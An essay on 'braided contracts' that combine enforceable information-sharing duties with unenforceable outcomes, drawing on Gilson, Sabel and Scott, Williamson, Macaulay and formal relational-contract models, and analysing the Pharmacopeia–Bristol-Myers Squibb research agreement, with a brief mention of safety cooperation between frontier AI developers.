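# Braided Contracts: Enforceable Information-Sharing, Unenforceable Outcomes, and Safety Cooperation Between AI Developers

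## Why innovation deals are hard to write and enforce

Companies use a braided contract when they want to develop something together that neither can yet describe. Apple and the contract manufacturer SCI had this problem in 1996, when Apple sold SCI its factory in Fountain, Colorado, and promised to buy a set share of its circuit boards and personal computers from SCI for three years (60% of the main boards in the first year). The agreement contained no specifications for those products, because computers changed so fast that nobody knew what Apple would be selling by the third year. The two companies had to work out what SCI would build, and at what price, as they went along.

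In a braided contract, the parties are legally bound to follow a process. They must share certain information at certain intervals, review the work together and refer disputes to senior managers. No court will enforce the promised result, such as a drug or a computer. For that, the parties rely on trust, which the compulsory exchange of information is supposed to build. The name comes from Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2009). Their article, *Contracting for Innovation*, describes such agreements in drug research, electronics and farm machinery. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, face a similar difficulty when they promise one another safety. Nobody can write down today what a safe enough model will look like in three years, but a duty to report test results is much easier to write down.

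### Two ways to enforce a promise

Formal enforcement means enforcement by a court, or by an arbitrator whose award the state will back, with power to compel evidence and impose a remedy. In *Braiding*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010) treat the power to compel evidence as the defining feature. They contrast a basketball referee, who watches the play, with a judge, who has to reconstruct events from the opposing parties' accounts. Without penalties for hiding or slanting documents, each side would withhold whatever hurt its case, and the court would know less than the parties do.

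In informal enforcement, the parties police the deal themselves. A firm that feels cheated can stop dealing with its partner, or damage the partner's reputation by telling others. Some people also reward fair dealing and punish unfair dealing even when they gain nothing by it. Gilson and colleagues cite experiments in which about half the subjects declined to exploit a partner, even though they would have profited and nobody could punish them.

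Whether formal or informal enforcement works depends on what the parties can observe and what they can prove in court. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court at acceptable cost, as with the weight of a delivered widget, which anyone can check on a scale. A fact is observable if the other party to the deal can see and judge it. A company can often tell whether its partner has made the "best efforts" it promised, but gathering enough evidence to persuade a judge might cost more than the dispute is worth. In that case, best efforts are observable but not verifiable, and only informal enforcement will work.

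The argument also rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk, where people can attach probabilities to possible futures, and uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer faces risk with house fires. It doesn't know which houses will burn, but it can set a premium because its records show roughly how many will. A drug company searching for a type of compound that nobody has made before has no such records. In *Contract, Uncertainty and Innovation*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott assign traditional contract law to risk and braiding to uncertainty, though they acknowledge in their 2009 article that the line is blurrier in practice. An ordinary sale also has unknowns, but they clear up during the life of the contract, whereas in joint development each answer tends to raise another question.

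Partners must also spend money before they earn any back. A supplier that buys a press to stamp one customer's part has made what economists call a specific investment, one that is worth little outside the relationship. Once the press arrives, the customer can demand a lower price, and the supplier will probably do better to accept than to walk away. Exploiting a partner who has already invested is a form of opportunism that economists call a hold-up. The risk of a hold-up does harm even if nobody attempts one. Each side foresees it and waits for the other to commit first, so a project that would have been profitable for both may never start.

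### Merging, or relying on the next order

One answer is to put both sides under a single owner. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms make some things themselves and buy others, and Oliver Williamson later developed a theory that predicts which they will choose. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), his Nobel prize lecture, explains that every complex contract has gaps because people can foresee only so much. When something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high, a partner may stop cooperating. With generic assets this hardly matters, since the buyer can find another supplier, and a plain market contract is enough. As the assets become more specific to the deal and the disturbances larger, the advantage shifts to what Williamson calls hierarchy, in which one firm owns both stages and managers settle by instruction what two firms would have fought over.

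For much of the twentieth century, big manufacturers were organized the way he said they should be. Makers of steel, cars, electric machinery and processed food tended to own their suppliers, their distributors or both, because an interruption in the supply of parts could ruin a plant full of single-purpose machines.

Two firms can also do without a merger or a judge as long as both want the next order. The classic evidence is *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay 1963), which draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. The businessmen often planned their deals only partly, and they seldom used the law to adjust a deal or settle a dispute. Many preferred to rely on "a man's word" or a handshake even when they stood to lose a lot. Ten of the twelve purchasing agents said the small print on their order forms frequently conflicted with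 that on the supplier's reply. They went ahead anyway unless the supplier's terms were really objectionable.

But Macaulay also found that most larger companies tried to plan carefully, and that 850 of the roughly 1,200 manufacturers that answered his request for documents used standard printed terms. They mostly did without lawsuits. Kostritsky (2021), in *A Paradigm Shift in Comparative Institutional Governance*, lists litigation expenses, lost flexibility and damage to the relationship as the costs Macaulay saw in suing. She also quotes a 1977 article in which he argued that firms litigate only to the extent that the continuing relationship is worth little and the expected return from the lawsuit is high. On her account, Williamson adopted Macaulay's habit of comparing institutions by their costs but applied it to a different pair, the market and the firm.

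Macaulay himself wrote that the likelihood of error from sampling bias "may be considerable", since all but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin and 17 made machinery. In 2000, Matthew Braham criticised the study for its lack of a sample and statistics. Macaulay replied, in the *Stone Soup Mini-Course* on the law blog Indisputably, that Braham had misunderstood the argument and that many others had found something similar in very different places. This defends the general pattern reasonably well, but it is weaker support for extending the pattern to joint research, because the machinery makers in the sample sold things that a buyer could specify with some effort.

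Even there, trouble tended to start with what the contract left unspecified. One car parts maker had several times bought expensive machines for which its engineers wrote careful specifications but neglected to require any particular result. An attorney and an auditor both told Macaulay that most contract disputes came from ambiguous specifications.

### What uncertainty does to courts and to partners

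Suppose a seller agrees to build a customised machine for $1 million, and the buyer expects to get $1.2 million of use out of it. They can write the deal in what Gilson and colleagues call hard terms, which fix the machine and the price whatever happens. That gives both the confidence to invest. But suppose the seller's cost then rises to $1.3 million. The buyer will still insist on delivery, since it gains $200,000. The seller loses $300,000, and together they are $100,000 worse off than if they had cancelled. They could renegotiate, and the seller would happily pay between $200,000 and $300,000 to get out. But if both sides expect to renegotiate, the hold-up problem returns. Whichever side has invested more will be in the weaker bargaining position, and a firm that knows this in advance will invest less.

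The parties can instead write soft terms, such as a duty to adjust the specifications in good faith if costs overrun. A court can then judge with hindsight that the parties lacked when they signed. But because it never saw their conduct, it must judge good faith by a proxy, something it can measure. A seller who suspects that the court will accept a proxy that is easy to satisfy has an incentive to deliver an inferior machine and call it an adjustment. Mixing hard and soft terms can reduce the problem somewhat, but Gilson and colleagues argue that both kinds of term work less well as uncertainty rises.

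The Boeing 787 was hard to contract for even though both parties could picture the finished plane. One group of suppliers made the wing and another made the fuselage. Neither could finish its design without the other's, so a change in one could force both to redo their work. In a project like this, there is no later date when the unknowns are resolved and someone can compare the result with the promise. To decide whether the wing maker had done well, a judge would first have to decide what wing it should have made.

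Economists have proposed another remedy for gaps in contracts, which is to agree beforehand who will decide what the contract leaves open. In venture capital, for example, the investor pays in stages and decides at each stage whether to continue. Because entrepreneurs talk to each other, investors who abuse that power damage their reputation. This arrangement requires the parties to know at the start whose misconduct to guard against and roughly which decisions will come up. Gilson and colleagues argue that the parties to a long joint development can know neither, because the party who should make the decisions keeps changing.

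Partners are much closer to the work than a judge, and they police each other tolerably well when uncertainty is low or moderate. They usually play tit for tat, in which a firm cooperates as long as its partner does and retaliates when the partner stops. But suppose uncertainty is high, and a drug company's partner reports after a year that its laboratory has found no compound worth testing. There may have been none to find, or the partner may have put its best chemists on a project of its own. If the drug company wrongly suspects the partner of diverting its chemists and holds back in response, the partner sees only the holding back and retaliates. The two then keep punishing each other until another mistake happens to restore cooperation.

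Game theorists call a setting like this noisy, and their remedy is to leave some apparent betrayals unpunished. Gilson and colleagues describe it as uncontroversial that this generous version of tit for tat does better than the strict one when mistakes are common. But generosity is much safer with a partner who is probably decent, and a firm has to judge that from the same conduct it cannot interpret. Reputation works poorly as a deterrent for a similar reason. Other firms have to know which partner was at fault before they can shun it, and they know less than either partner does. One lawyer in Macaulay's study was sick of clients telling him "We can trust old Max". He said the problem was the lack of an agreement that both sides understood, not Max's honesty.

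### Buying in what firms should have made themselves

Work on braiding began with the observation that many firms in fast-moving industries were selling off operations and working with outside firms instead of merging. This was surprising because, if judges cannot police innovation deals and partners can barely do so themselves, these firms should have been the most eager to merge. General Motors, whose purchases of suppliers in the 1920s had become a textbook example of why firms merge, had sold off many of its component makers. IBM had done the same and was buying in devices that it had long insisted on making itself. Large drug companies were looking for compounds together with small start-ups that had better tools for screening molecules. Gilson and colleagues, who published these examples in April 2009, call the trend vertical disintegration.

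Their explanation is that no single company could stay at the front of every technology its product needed. Uncertainty also weakened the case for merging. Dedicated machinery pays for itself only over long production runs, and volatile markets shortened those runs, so firms invested less in the machinery that common ownership was meant to protect. Size didn't help firms foresee new technologies either. Gilson and colleagues draw on the management scholar Clayton Christensen, who argued that the firms best at the current technology are often the last to notice the one that will replace it.

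Few people dispute that the disintegration happened, but there are rival accounts of what replaced the merged firm. The economist Richard Langlois holds that firms learned to standardise the interfaces between components, so that each supplier could make its piece without knowing much about the rest. If so, the investments had become less specific, and Williamson would expect firms to buy from outsiders. Gilson and colleagues object that a fixed interface reduces performance and can trap a firm in an obsolete design. They cite Christensen's study of hard disk drives, in which the performance of the components fully predicted that of the finished drive only at the cheap end of the market. The historians Naomi Lamoreaux, Daniel Raff and Peter Temin argue, more in line with Macaulay, that cheaper travel and communication let firms keep up long-term relationships at a distance. The objection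 to this account is that firms relying on relationships alone would have had little use for the complicated contracts they were signing.

That last objection seems right, but the evidence for the alternative was thin in 2009. Gilson and colleagues had started from twelve contracts and described three in detail, and they wrote that they did not yet know how typical the three were. Still, the contracts were strange enough to need explaining. The parties had set up elaborate arrangements for reporting to each other, evaluating the work and settling disagreements, but in the agreement between the tractor maker Deere and its parts supplier Stanadyne, neither side had any enforceable duty to buy or sell until Deere placed an order.

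## The theory of how required information-sharing builds trust

The only binding part of the agreement between Deere and Stanadyne concerned how the two companies would learn about each other. Stanadyne could enter Achieving Excellence, a Deere programme in which suppliers move up through ranks as Deere gains experience of their work. Gilson and colleagues compare this with the contract under which Fisher Body supplied car bodies to General Motors in the 1920s. The legal scholar Victor Goldberg has shown that no court could have enforced that contract, and that the lawyers who drafted it would have known this. On this reading, the written terms in both cases were meant to organise the learning, and orders would follow if that went well.

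This theory makes sense only if two companies can create trust. Gilson and colleagues claim that companies now write contracts to do that where there was little or no trust before. Most earlier work treated trust as something companies either had or lacked when they met, so the contract had to rely on whatever trust was already there. Gilson and colleagues use the word in two senses. A company has to believe that its partner won't exploit it, and also that the partner can do the work. For example, a company might trust a laboratory to be honest but not to find compounds.

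### From reports to switching costs

The theory starts with a legal duty to report. A laboratory working with a drug company, for example, might have to report every quarter on the compounds it has tested and open its records to the company's chemists. In the early stages, either party can usually leave after reading the reports, so they are legally obliged to share what they find but not to continue the project. The duty has to be legal because the parties start as strangers. Neither has good reason to trust the other to keep its word once breaking it becomes profitable, and neither would share anything valuable without some assurance.

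Reports and visits then make the partner's conduct observable. Suppose again that the drug company's partner announces after a year that it has found nothing worth testing. If the company has read four quarterly reports and its chemists have spent time in the laboratory, it will know roughly how many compounds the partner screened and who did the work. It can then judge whether the partner slacked off, though it may still be unable to prove it in court.

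Each side also learns what the other is like to work with, including how it behaves when they disagree. The first exchanges take place before either has invested much, so a company that discovers a bad partner can leave with little loss. An opportunist can still behave well for a year and cheat later, when there is more to take. Gilson and colleagues reply that behaving well takes time and effort, and that a cooperative company gets more in return because it can carry its good reputation to the next partner, while an opportunist puts in the same effort for a reputation it will soon lose. They concede that an opportunist can perhaps fool one partner and come out ahead. When a single project is very valuable, that may be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

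The rest of the argument depends on switching costs, which are what a party would have to spend to replace its partner with an equally capable one. If Apple had wanted to replace SCI after two years, it would have lost time, since the two had engineered the products and the production methods together. It would also have known less about what the new supplier could do, and would have had to learn through one dispute after another how that supplier behaved in an argument. These costs grow as the work goes on. Here the parties raise them on purpose, and at about the same pace on both sides, although economists generally regard such costs as a nuisance that keeps customers with a supplier they would rather leave. A supplier that buys a press to stamp one customer's part is exposed from the first day, while its customer is not. When two companies spend two years learning about each other, both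 are exposed, and the more they would lose from a break-up, the less attractive cheating becomes.

Gilson and colleagues don't think the prospect of further orders could do the same job, because the partners have to come up with the new product early and can't count on a long series of deals to reward and punish each other. They are also sceptical about reputation. Most drug projects fail, so outsiders will put one more failure down to bad luck, which makes a reputation in that business hard to gain or lose.

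### The contract referee

Even with required reports, the companies can misread each other. A chemist who says "good idea, but what about the side effects?" may be trying to help, but the other company may hear someone stalling. The contracts therefore have a second binding part, which Gilson and colleagues call the contract referee mechanism. A joint committee with members from each company runs the project and must reach unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement on important decisions. If it can't, the question goes to senior managers on each side, and sometimes then to the two chief executives.

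A unanimity rule pushes the parties to share information, although the veto it gives each of them can also be used for hold-up. A sceptic on the committee can refuse to approve the next stage until the enthusiasts produce more data. And a party that could have used its veto to extract a concession, and didn't, has given its partner a fairly credible sign of good faith.

Escalation is meant to discourage obstinacy. Senior managers are busy and expect their subordinates to solve problems themselves. A committee member who keeps resisting good evidence will have to explain himself to an impatient boss, who will hear the other side's version from her counterpart. The whole committee may also suffer for one member's stubbornness, which gives the others a reason to pressure him. Macaulay had seen something similar inside single firms, where salesmen who had to face angry customers pressured the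 production staff responsible.

The committee also matters for noisy tit for tat. Leaving some apparent betrayals unpunished works when misunderstandings are occasional. Gilson and colleagues argue that when companies keep doing new things with unfamiliar partners, this forgiveness no longer stops the cycle of retaliation, which escalates until the relationship ends. The contract referee mechanism reduces the number of misunderstandings. Suppose a laboratory moves two chemists off a joint project. Without a committee, the drug company sees only that progress has slowed, so it cuts its own team, and the laboratory responds by holding back data. With a committee, the drug company asks about the delay at the next meeting and learns that one chemist has resigned and the other is repairing a machine. If the laboratory had a less innocent reason, the drug company's managers can ask for the chemists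 back instead of ending the project.

Gilson and colleagues acknowledge that they could have based the whole theory on self-interest, as an account of when a forgiving strategy beats a strict one. They include a taste for fairness because the experiments persuade them that some people have one, and because a calculating manager can reasonably decide whom to rely on to be fair.

Gilson and colleagues use a drug research deal between Bristol-Myers Squibb and the small firm Pharmacopeia to explain why chief executives would agree to such an elaborate system. They reason backwards from the possibility that the deal fails. The chief executive of the company paying for the research wants the right to pull out, but wants to use it only when pulling out is the correct decision, so she needs good information from the people below her. The chief executive of the smaller firm needs to know that the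 process is fair, or he would protect himself by withholding information. Gilson and colleagues call this explanation a "just-so story" and think the solution probably emerged gradually in practice. They built the theory to fit existing contracts, so those contracts can't also confirm it. The 2009 article also says that it used its three contracts to frame the theory, not to prove it.

### Why the penalties have to be low-powered

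Gilson and colleagues think that even if a few legal duties help, adding more of them, with heavier penalties, would ruin the arrangement because of what economists call crowding out, in which adding legal penalties weakens voluntary cooperation.

They distinguish two kinds of enforcement. High-powered enforcement applies the ordinary remedies for breach when a party fails to deliver the promised result. The usual remedy is expectation damages, which put the injured party where full performance would have put it. Low-powered enforcement punishes only a provable refusal to collaborate or a misuse of shared information, such as secretly using a partner's compounds for one's own research. Damages are then limited in principle to what the injured party spent in reliance on the agreement (reliance damages). Even a large award against a company that stole its partner's data would be low-powered,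 because the court would be punishing the theft and not the failure to find a drug.

Heavy penalties do harm partly by changing how people understand the relationship. Gilson and colleagues cite a study of day-care centres in which parents came later after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they now saw the fine as the price of extra care. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described contracts this way in 1897, writing that the duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. A firm that thinks like this will perform only if that is cheaper than paying the damages. A company that demands large damages at the outset for every possible failure also appears to expect bad faith, and its partner may reasonably wonder whether it would return a favour. Ending a relationship after someone has cheated doesn't give this impression,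 because nobody had to announce it in advance.

The other harm is that the parties stop telling each other things. In American contract law only one party can be "the breacher". That party pays damages and loses whatever it had already earned under the contract, even if the other side behaved nearly as badly. Gilson and colleagues compare the rule to a first-strike nuclear weapon, since whoever pins the breach on the other takes all the gains and leaves it with all the losses. Suppose the laboratory realises in the sixth month that its method won't work and wants to change the plan. Under a contract that promised a result, the drug company might treat the request as notice that the laboratory doesn't intend to perform, and declare it in breach, so the laboratory's lawyers will tell it not to ask. The drug company then never finds out about the problem, and it loses the chance to show the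 laboratory what sort of partner it is by responding generously.

Companies can't easily write a contract that avoids this problem. A court may refuse to uphold damages that the parties have set unreasonably low, and the law leaves little room for proportionate responses. Until there is a breach, the other side can also ignore any request for an adjustment, even one that would reduce the damage. Under a braided contract, by contrast, the laboratory has promised to tell the committee if the method fails.

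Gilson and colleagues say that building trust through the contract itself "may well" remove the danger of crowding out. The hedge is appropriate because, when they wrote, many more experiments had found that formal enforcement weakened cooperation than that it helped. Their strongest support was a 2004 experiment by Sergio Lazzarini, Gary Miller and Todd Zenger, in which enforcing only the provable terms improved cooperation on the others when the same buyers and sellers had some chance of dealing again. The experimenters concluded that low-cost contracts were important for cooperation when further dealings were not very likely.

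### When cheating stops paying

The argument comes down to a comparison between what a party gains by cheating and what it expects to lose:

expected sanction + switching cost > gain from cheating

The expected sanction is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the victim can prove its case. A made-up example, not taken from the articles, shows how legal sanctions and switching costs can together deter cheating. Suppose cheating gains a company 5, and each quarterly review adds 2 to its switching cost. With no legal sanction, the company has a reason to cheat until the third review, when the switching cost reaches 6. A sanction of 12 with a 50% chance of proof adds an expected sanction of 6 from the first day, which is enough to deter cheating before the third review.

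| Stage | Switching cost | Expected sanction | Total | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first review | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| After the first review | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| After the second review | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| After the third review | 6 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

After the third review, the parties would have no reason to cheat even if they dropped the legal terms. This is the sequence Gilson and colleagues mean when they write that the partners must rely largely on legal duties at the beginning.

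The result is sensitive to the numbers, though. A sanction of 12 is generous if courts award only reliance damages, because the victim won't have spent much at first. If it spends 3 a quarter, the expected award after the first review is 1.5 and the switching cost is 2, a total of 3.5, so cheating is still the better choice. Honesty is the better choice only from the second review, when the total reaches 7. Low-powered enforcement is therefore weakest early on, when the theory most depends on it.

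Sharing little of value at first keeps the initial gain from cheating small, but the gain grows as the sharing does. If it starts at 1 and rises by 3 with each review, the switching cost alone never catches up. With the expected sanction of 6 added, the cost of cheating exceeds the gain until the fifth review, when both equal 16. After the sixth, cheating is the better choice.

The partner also has to notice the cheating. A company that expects to get away with it half the time will count only half of its switching cost, so in the original example it would cooperate only after the sixth review. The legal sanction applies only to cheating that a court can recognise, such as running a secret research team, and not to a laboratory quietly assigning its second-best chemists to the project. Gilson and colleagues deliberately leave the partners to deal with that kind of shirking. In the early rounds,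 little prevents it except the low stakes and the other side's freedom to leave.

### Dividing the proceeds

Switching costs protect the parties only while they need each other. Once the laboratory has found a promising compound, the drug company can take it through clinical trials alone and may be tempted to demand a lower royalty than it agreed to. The company can afford to shelve the compound for a year, but a small laboratory that is short of cash probably can't afford to wait that long.

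The remedy that Gilson and colleagues found in drug contracts is a series of options, each of which opens when the previous one lapses. The drug company has the first option to develop the compound, on terms fixed at the start. If it declines, or gives up partway through the trials, the rights go to the laboratory, which can then offer the compound to other companies. The drug company's threat to stop work unless the laboratory accepts a lower royalty is much weaker if stopping means that a competitor may get the drug. The threat also weakens with every successful trial, because the compound's promise becomes clearer to everyone. This assumes that other companies can judge the compound for themselves. If they can't, they will wonder whether the first company gave it up because it was flawed.

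Ordinary, high-powered enforcement suits this stage because most of the uncertainty is gone. The compound exists, and someone has to decide whether to develop it. The parties can specify in advance who decides and what happens if the answer is no, and a judge can tell whether they complied.

The partners need to agree at the start on how to divide the proceeds. Gilson and colleagues consider what would happen if the contract left this open. The better the search went, the more each side would worry that the other was about to take everything, and each would start to hide results to use in bargaining. They would then share least just as they were about to succeed.

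The terms that govern the end of a collaboration also must not apply during the search. If the penalties for failing to develop a drug applied to the search for one, the laboratory would again have a reason to keep quiet about its failures. Game theorists point out that a known last round can also undermine cooperation, because if cheating pays in that round, nobody has much reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning can extend back to the first round. Gilson and colleagues answer briefly that cooperation doesn't unravel because the partners still need each other's work while the outcome is in doubt. The options probably help too, since they leave less to gain by cheating at the end.

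### What the theory takes for granted

The theory assumes that the two companies can make more together than apart. Gilson and colleagues say that rational parties will pursue a project when it yields a surplus and drop it when it doesn't, so courts can leave that decision to them. The assumption is plausible for their examples, in which each side has something the other lacks. The drug company has money and experience with clinical trials, and the laboratory has better ways to screen molecules.

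Without a joint gain, switching costs deter cheating much less, because a company can always do without a partner. If the whole project is worth only 4 to a company, it can't lose more than 4 from a break-up, however much a replacement would cost, so switching costs alone won't deter it from cheating that gains it 5. Companies that sell competing products are the most likely to be in this position, because what one of them learns in a quarterly review may be worth more as intelligence about a rival than as help with the project.

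A more awkward problem is that switching costs discourage the victim, as well as the cheat, from leaving. After the third review in the example, leaving would cost each company 6. If one starts doing sloppy work that costs the other 4, the other will stay, and the sloppy company knows it. The loss that was supposed to deter cheating happens only if the victim leaves, and every review makes leaving more expensive.

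Gilson and colleagues see this danger. At the limit, they say, the relationship becomes a game of chicken, in which each side threatens to walk out and hopes the other will give way first. They answer that by then the parties will have learned from earlier disputes whether they are dealing with a bully. They also point to the exits in the contracts, such as Deere's freedom not to order anything from Stanadyne. But that freedom protects Deere less the longer it designs its products around Stanadyne's parts, because its alternatives get worse.

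Gilson and colleagues are much more critical of arrangements that tie the partners together from the start. In Japan, companies in a *keiretsu*, a group linked by shareholdings, have traditionally made long-term commitments first and then worked out how to cooperate. Gilson and colleagues report that these groups had been under strain for a decade or more. They also describe an American joint venture that one of its own lawyers called a "haven for shirkers". Idle employees of both parent companies had asked to transfer there, expecting that nobody would notice their idleness, and managers had sent colleagues there who annoyed them with new ideas. The head of a Taiwanese computer-parts company told a researcher that suppliers who know their customer can't leave don't bother to improve.

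The evidence is admittedly anecdotal, and it seems to me to also support a conclusion that is unwelcome for the theory, which is that partners in a braided relationship that has lasted ten years can't easily leave. The gradual approach is still safer because a company can find out that its partner is lazy before it is stuck with that partner, though this doesn't help much if the partner becomes lazy afterwards.

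Gilson and colleagues also assume that people's styles are fairly stable, so that someone who cooperates this year will cooperate next year. The experiments behind this assumption studied individuals rather than companies. Gilson and colleagues reply that these projects depend on small, dedicated teams. This is reasonable, but teams change, and when people leave, some of what the other side has learned about its partner no longer applies. An employee may also cheat a partner even when this hurts her own company, for instance because she receives her annual bonus before the partner retaliates.

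### Formal models of learning to cooperate

Economists began modeling formal and informal enforcement together well before braiding had a name. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy showed in a 1994 model of pay that a good enough formal contract can make informal promises impossible to sustain. A firm that breaks its word can fall back on the formal contract, so it loses little, and its workers know that. This kind of crowding out doesn't depend on psychology. It is also a separate reason to keep the legal part of a braided contract thin, since partners with almost no enforceable right to a result have more to lose if the informal side collapses. Watson (2021), *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, presents a general framework that combines the two kinds of enforcement and builds on the theory of repeated games. Its running example is a principal who hires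 an agent, which is rather different from two companies both trying to invent something.

Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, study why cooperation might need to grow slowly when someone who cheats can start again with a new partner who knows nothing about it. If every new relationship has to begin with a low level of cooperation, cheaters lose out by starting again, which deters cheating. But any two partners would be tempted to skip the slow beginning and cooperate fully at once, which would remove the deterrent for everyone. Ghosh and Ray find that partners have their own reason to go slowly if they are unsure how patient the other is. This supports Gilson and colleagues' view that early rounds should be small while the parties learn about each other. It also suggests that partners who already feel sure of each other might not start small.

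The closest match to the braiding argument is the model in *Building Routines* (Chassang 2010), in which two players have conflicting interests and one doesn't yet know when and how the other can help her. An earlier working paper of the same title (Chassang 2008) gives the example of a new plant manager and her maintenance team. In each period the manager decides whether to pay a cost to keep working with the team. If she does, the team chooses from the repairs that are possible that day. Some take effort and may get the production line running. Others take no effort and achieve nothing, but look like work. The manager can see which repairs were possible and which one the team chose. The team knows which kinds are useful, but at first she doesn't.

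When a repair fails early on, she can't tell whether the team was unlucky or only pretended to try. If she never reacts to failure, the team has no reason to make an effort, so she sometimes has to withdraw for a while even though the team did nothing wrong. Once a kind of repair has worked, she knows it is useful. From then on she can check whether the team attempted it when it was possible, and if it fails she has no reason to suspect them. The relationship is therefore fragile at first but becomes sturdy, much as Gilson and colleagues describe. They cite Chassang for the point that partners who know each other better can be more patient.

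But in the model, suspicion and pointless punishments return every time the team tries something new. Eventually this harm outweighs the benefit of learning about another repair, and both partners do best to stick to the repairs they know. Two pairs of partners who start out identical can settle into different routines because of early luck, and a pair may keep a poor routine despite overwhelming evidence that a better one exists.

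This is a problem for a theory about innovation, because innovation means trying new things. It also suggests that seeing what a partner does isn't enough. The manager in Chassang's model has full reports from the first day, but she learns which repairs are useful only when one of them succeeds. If a useful method works one time in ten, she will need ten attempts on average to recognise it. In a drug project that reports every quarter, that might take years.

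Gilson and colleagues would presumably answer that partners learn about each other's character as well as about particular tasks, and that what they learn about character carries over to the next task. Chassang's players can't learn this way, because the manager is unsure which repairs work, not what sort of people are on the team. He discusses earlier models by Watson (1999, 2002), in which partners hold back at first to screen out bad types, and treats them as complementary to his own. If what partners learn about character carries over, two companies can change projects every year and keep the trust they have built, but if they mostly learn about tasks, they will have to go through the fragile stage again each time the work changes.

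## What real collaboration agreements require

The contract that Gilson and colleagues analyse most closely, Pharmacopeia's *Collaboration and License Agreement* (1997) with Bristol-Myers Squibb (BMS), is public. It set up a joint search for drugs. Pharmacopeia was a small New Jersey company that made large collections of chemical compounds ("libraries") and had a fast way of testing them. BMS would pay for the research and then develop and sell whatever came out of it.

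The public copy omits the payments, some of the time limits and the names of the biological targets. The Pharma Letter's *BM-S & Pharmacopeia In $40 Million Alliance* (1997) reported that the targets were two chemokine receptors, proteins with a role in inflammatory diseases such as asthma, and that the deal could be worth about $40 million before royalties. Lisa Seachrist, a reporter who covered the deal, noted that a year earlier Pharmacopeia had announced a molecule that acted against an inflammatory chemokine. The agreement also covered promising compounds that either company had found before it took effect. So although nobody could specify the eventual drug, there was less uncertainty than the theory suggests when it describes the future as unknowable.

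### What the two companies had to do

Each year the companies had to agree on a written research plan, with objectives for the year and tasks for each side. Within 30 days of the end of every quarter, each had to report on its work in writing and hand over its data on the compounds. A more detailed report was due every six months. Each company also had to keep proper scientific records, give the other reasonable access to them, disclose inventions promptly, and let the other's scientists visit its laboratories and talk informally with the people there.

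Neither company had to share everything. Pharmacopeia didn't have to reveal its proprietary screening technology, which was much of the reason BMS had come to it, and BMS had to share only data useful for the joint work. BMS could therefore learn what Pharmacopeia had found and what its staff were like to work with, without learning how to do the screening.

A research steering committee with three members from each company ran the project. It had to meet at least quarterly, decide everything unanimously, and keep minutes and a written record of every decision. Disagreements went first to the senior vice presidents in charge of drug discovery, then to Pharmacopeia's chief executive and the president of BMS's Pharmaceutical Research Institute. Gilson and colleagues describe this last step as a meeting of the two chief executives, but BMS's representative was its head of research. He or she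 would presumably have been more patient with a dispute about two receptors than BMS's chief executive, so the threat of escalation may have been a little milder than in the theory.

The committee's decisions also affected money. It set the criteria for a compound to count as a lead and decided when the research moved from its third phase to its fourth, which raised the rate BMS had to pay Pharmacopeia. Because the committee had to be unanimous, the three BMS members could delay a step that would cost their employer money, and Pharmacopeia could only take the matter to their superiors.

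BMS owed Pharmacopeia a bonus for each sufficiently improved compound, and the amount depended on how quickly the compound appeared. But Pharmacopeia owed nothing if no such compound appeared. Both companies disclaimed any guarantee of success and agreed that failing to develop a drug would not be a breach. This clause fits the theory better than any other in the contract.

### What an arbitrator could check

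According to Gilson and colleagues, disputes the executives couldn't settle went to mediation and then to three expert arbitrators, whose award was final. The table sorts the main duties by how easily those arbitrators could have established a breach.

| Duty | Fairly easy to prove | Hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Send quarterly and six-monthly reports | A report was late or missing | A report left out something useful |
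| Open laboratories and records | A company refused a reasonable visit or kept no records | Its scientists were guarded in conversation |
| Use "all reasonable efforts" on the research | Nobody qualified was working on it | The best chemists were working on something else |
| Decide by unanimous committee | The committee didn't meet, or one side acted without a vote | A member used the veto in bad faith |
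| Refer disputes upwards | The executives never met | They met but didn't try to agree |
| Keep the partner's information confidential | A company passed a document to an outsider | Its chemists drew on what they had learned in other work |
| Pharmacopeia: do no work on the same targets for anyone else | It signed a research deal with another company | It quietly ran a small programme of its own |
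| BMS: develop the compounds afterwards | BMS stopped all work on them | BMS worked on them less hard than on its own |

An arbitrator can usually judge whether the parties have met their duties to report, meet and keep information confidential, but usually not whether they have been candid or made enough effort. Gilson and colleagues suggest that the process lets executives, and ultimately courts, verify as much of the parties' conduct as possible. Signed plans and minutes certainly give an arbitrator better evidence than the parties' recollections alone.

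The row on effort fits the theory less well. Low-powered enforcement is supposed to exclude sanctions for investing too little in the joint work, yet both companies were legally required to use all reasonable efforts, including staff with sufficient skills and experience. If one of them broke a material duty and didn't fix it within 60 days, the other could end the agreement and still pursue any remedy the law allowed. Gilson and colleagues themselves note that the arbitration terms put no limit on damages.

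So the companies didn't write low-powered enforcement into this contract. In practice the sanctions would have been weak because poor effort is hard to prove, but that depends on who is judging. Three arbitrators who knew drug discovery could probably recognise a half-hearted screening programme more easily than a judge could.

### How BMS could leave

The contract let BMS end the research at any time, without cause, on 90 days' notice. Pharmacopeia could leave only if BMS committed a serious breach or became insolvent. Gilson and colleagues describe BMS's right more narrowly. They write that, apart from cases such as breach or insolvency, BMS could stop funding the research only if the top executives had failed to resolve a dispute.

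What BMS lost by leaving in the first three years depended on how it left.

| | BMS leaves without cause | BMS leaves after a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Pharmacopeia | A termination payment (the public copy omits the amount) | Research funding for two more quarters after the quarter in which it gives notice |
| BMS's licences to the compounds | End | Continue, and BMS still owes milestone payments and royalties |
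| Pharmacopeia's duty not to work on the same targets for others | Ends | Continues for a further period |

If the search had found nothing, the licences were worth little, and BMS lost little more than the payment by leaving without cause. But if Pharmacopeia had just found a promising compound, BMS would also lose the compound. It could keep it only by first taking its complaint through the committee and both levels of executives. The contract did not ban leaving, but the risk of losing a compound gave BMS a reason to argue its complaint first, which is roughly the behaviour the theory prescribes.

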